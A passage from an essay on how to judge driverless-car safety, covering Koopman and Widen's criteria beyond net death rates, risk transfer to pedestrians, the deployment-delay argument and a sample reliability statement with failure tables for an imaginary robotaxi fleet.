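| No transfer of risk to vulnerable groups | Fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians |
| Almost no negligent driving, and competent defensive driving | Running a red light, or turning in front of a speeding car |
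| Conformance to industry safety standards | Relying on road tests alone |
| No unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour | Rolling through stop signs |
| Attention to ethics and fairness | Blaming a test driver whose working conditions made inattention likely |

Part of their argument is that a new fleet's death rate is hard to measure and a fair human baseline is hard to find. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

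A net figure can also include a safety benefit that doesn't come from the driving software. Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, the same drivers would have 80 in cars with automatic emergency braking, and driverless cars with that braking have 90. The driverless cars have 10 per cent fewer crashes than the older cars, but the software has raised crashes by 12.5 per cent compared with people driving cars with the same braking. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than with it off.

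Their other arguments would apply even if everyone knew the net figure exactly. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but the people it still kills are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who considers a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the additional pedestrians killed may never have used the cars. The law does not offset lives this way either, so having saved a thousand people would not excuse a driver who commits a homicide.

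The opposing argument is that delaying deployment also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute it to a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who argued for deploying the cars once they are even modestly safer than human drivers. People in the United States drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. At the rate Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, about 43,000 people die over that distance. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did all of that driving, about 4,300 fewer people would die each year. If they did 1 per cent of it, about 43 fewer would die. Some people would even accept more deaths at first if that brought a much safer technology sooner. Koopman and Widen object that today's road users would bear the risk for a benefit that might never arrive.

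The two sides disagree less when a developer can remove the problem. A car that rolls through stop signs needs a software change, and the delay from requiring one would lead to few deaths. Goodall's case is harder if no redesign can protect the pedestrians. Rejecting the vehicle would then save 100 pedestrians but leave 1,000 car occupants to die. Koopman and Widen mostly reply that the public is unlikely to accept shifting risk from occupants to pedestrians. That prediction may be true, but it does not establish that rejecting the vehicle is right. Consent is a better reason, since passengers choose the car and its benefits while pedestrians receive only the added risk.

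Checking the extra criteria also requires much more driving. If a group suffers a tenth of all road deaths, showing that its death rate has not risen takes ten times as many miles as for the overall rate, or about 2.75 billion without a death in that group. Waymo's fleet would need 13 years to drive that far at its current pace. In practice, assessors would have to use injuries, which are more common. The best evidence so far is the 92 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes in Waymo's peer-reviewed study, which shows no transfer of risk to pedestrians.

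A company that publishes data on harm by type of victim and cause lets readers judge a system by its total harm or by whether it transfers risk from one group to another. Readers who care only about the total need these data because the total must include pedestrians, and those who object to a transfer of risk need them to show that one has occurred.

### A model reliability statement

A company could use a single page to report most of what a failure rate alone leaves out. The statement below is for an imaginary robotaxi fleet that has used one software version for a month.

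| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Function | Carry passengers to their destination without a crash, without entering impassable water and without blocking a lane for two minutes or more |
| Conditions | Mapped city roads up to 45 mph in two named cities, day and night; 4% of miles in heavy rain, none in snow; departures from these conditions count as failures if the car handles them badly |
| Exposure | 17 million driverless miles, including 40 encounters with impassable water |
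| Software version | 7.2 for every mile, with the same sensors and the same procedure for remote help |
| Dependence between hazards | 8% of stalled vehicles appeared in heavy rain, twice the share expected by chance; the cars failed in 2 of 100 staged tests combining the two |
| Shared causes | No citywide outage during the month, so no measured rate; remote staff can clear 10 requests a minute, against an expected peak of 30 |

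A second table gives severity and confidence separately for each kind of failure, which avoids having to weigh blocked lanes against injuries.

| Failure | Count | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with death or serious injury | 0 | 0 | 0.18 per million miles |
| Crash with any injury | 10 | 0.59 per million miles | 1.0 per million miles |
| Lane blocked for two minutes or more (longest: 47 minutes) | 340 | 20 per million miles | 22 per million miles |
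| Drove into impassable water | 1 in 40 encounters | 2.5% | 11% |

The single flood would have a negligible effect on the failure rate per mile, but the fleet might fail in as many as one in nine encounters with floods. The shared-cause entry also shows that remote staff would fall behind during the first large outage.

For an AI agent, the company would count tasks instead of miles, and the software version would include the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. The company could also add the share of failures that the agent flagged.

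If the company also broke the counts down by condition, a reader could reweight the rates to match conditions in another city, though a month of driving gives only a rough answer. For example, if 3 of the 10 injury crashes happened in heavy rain, the true rate in heavy rain could be from 0.9 to 13 per million miles.
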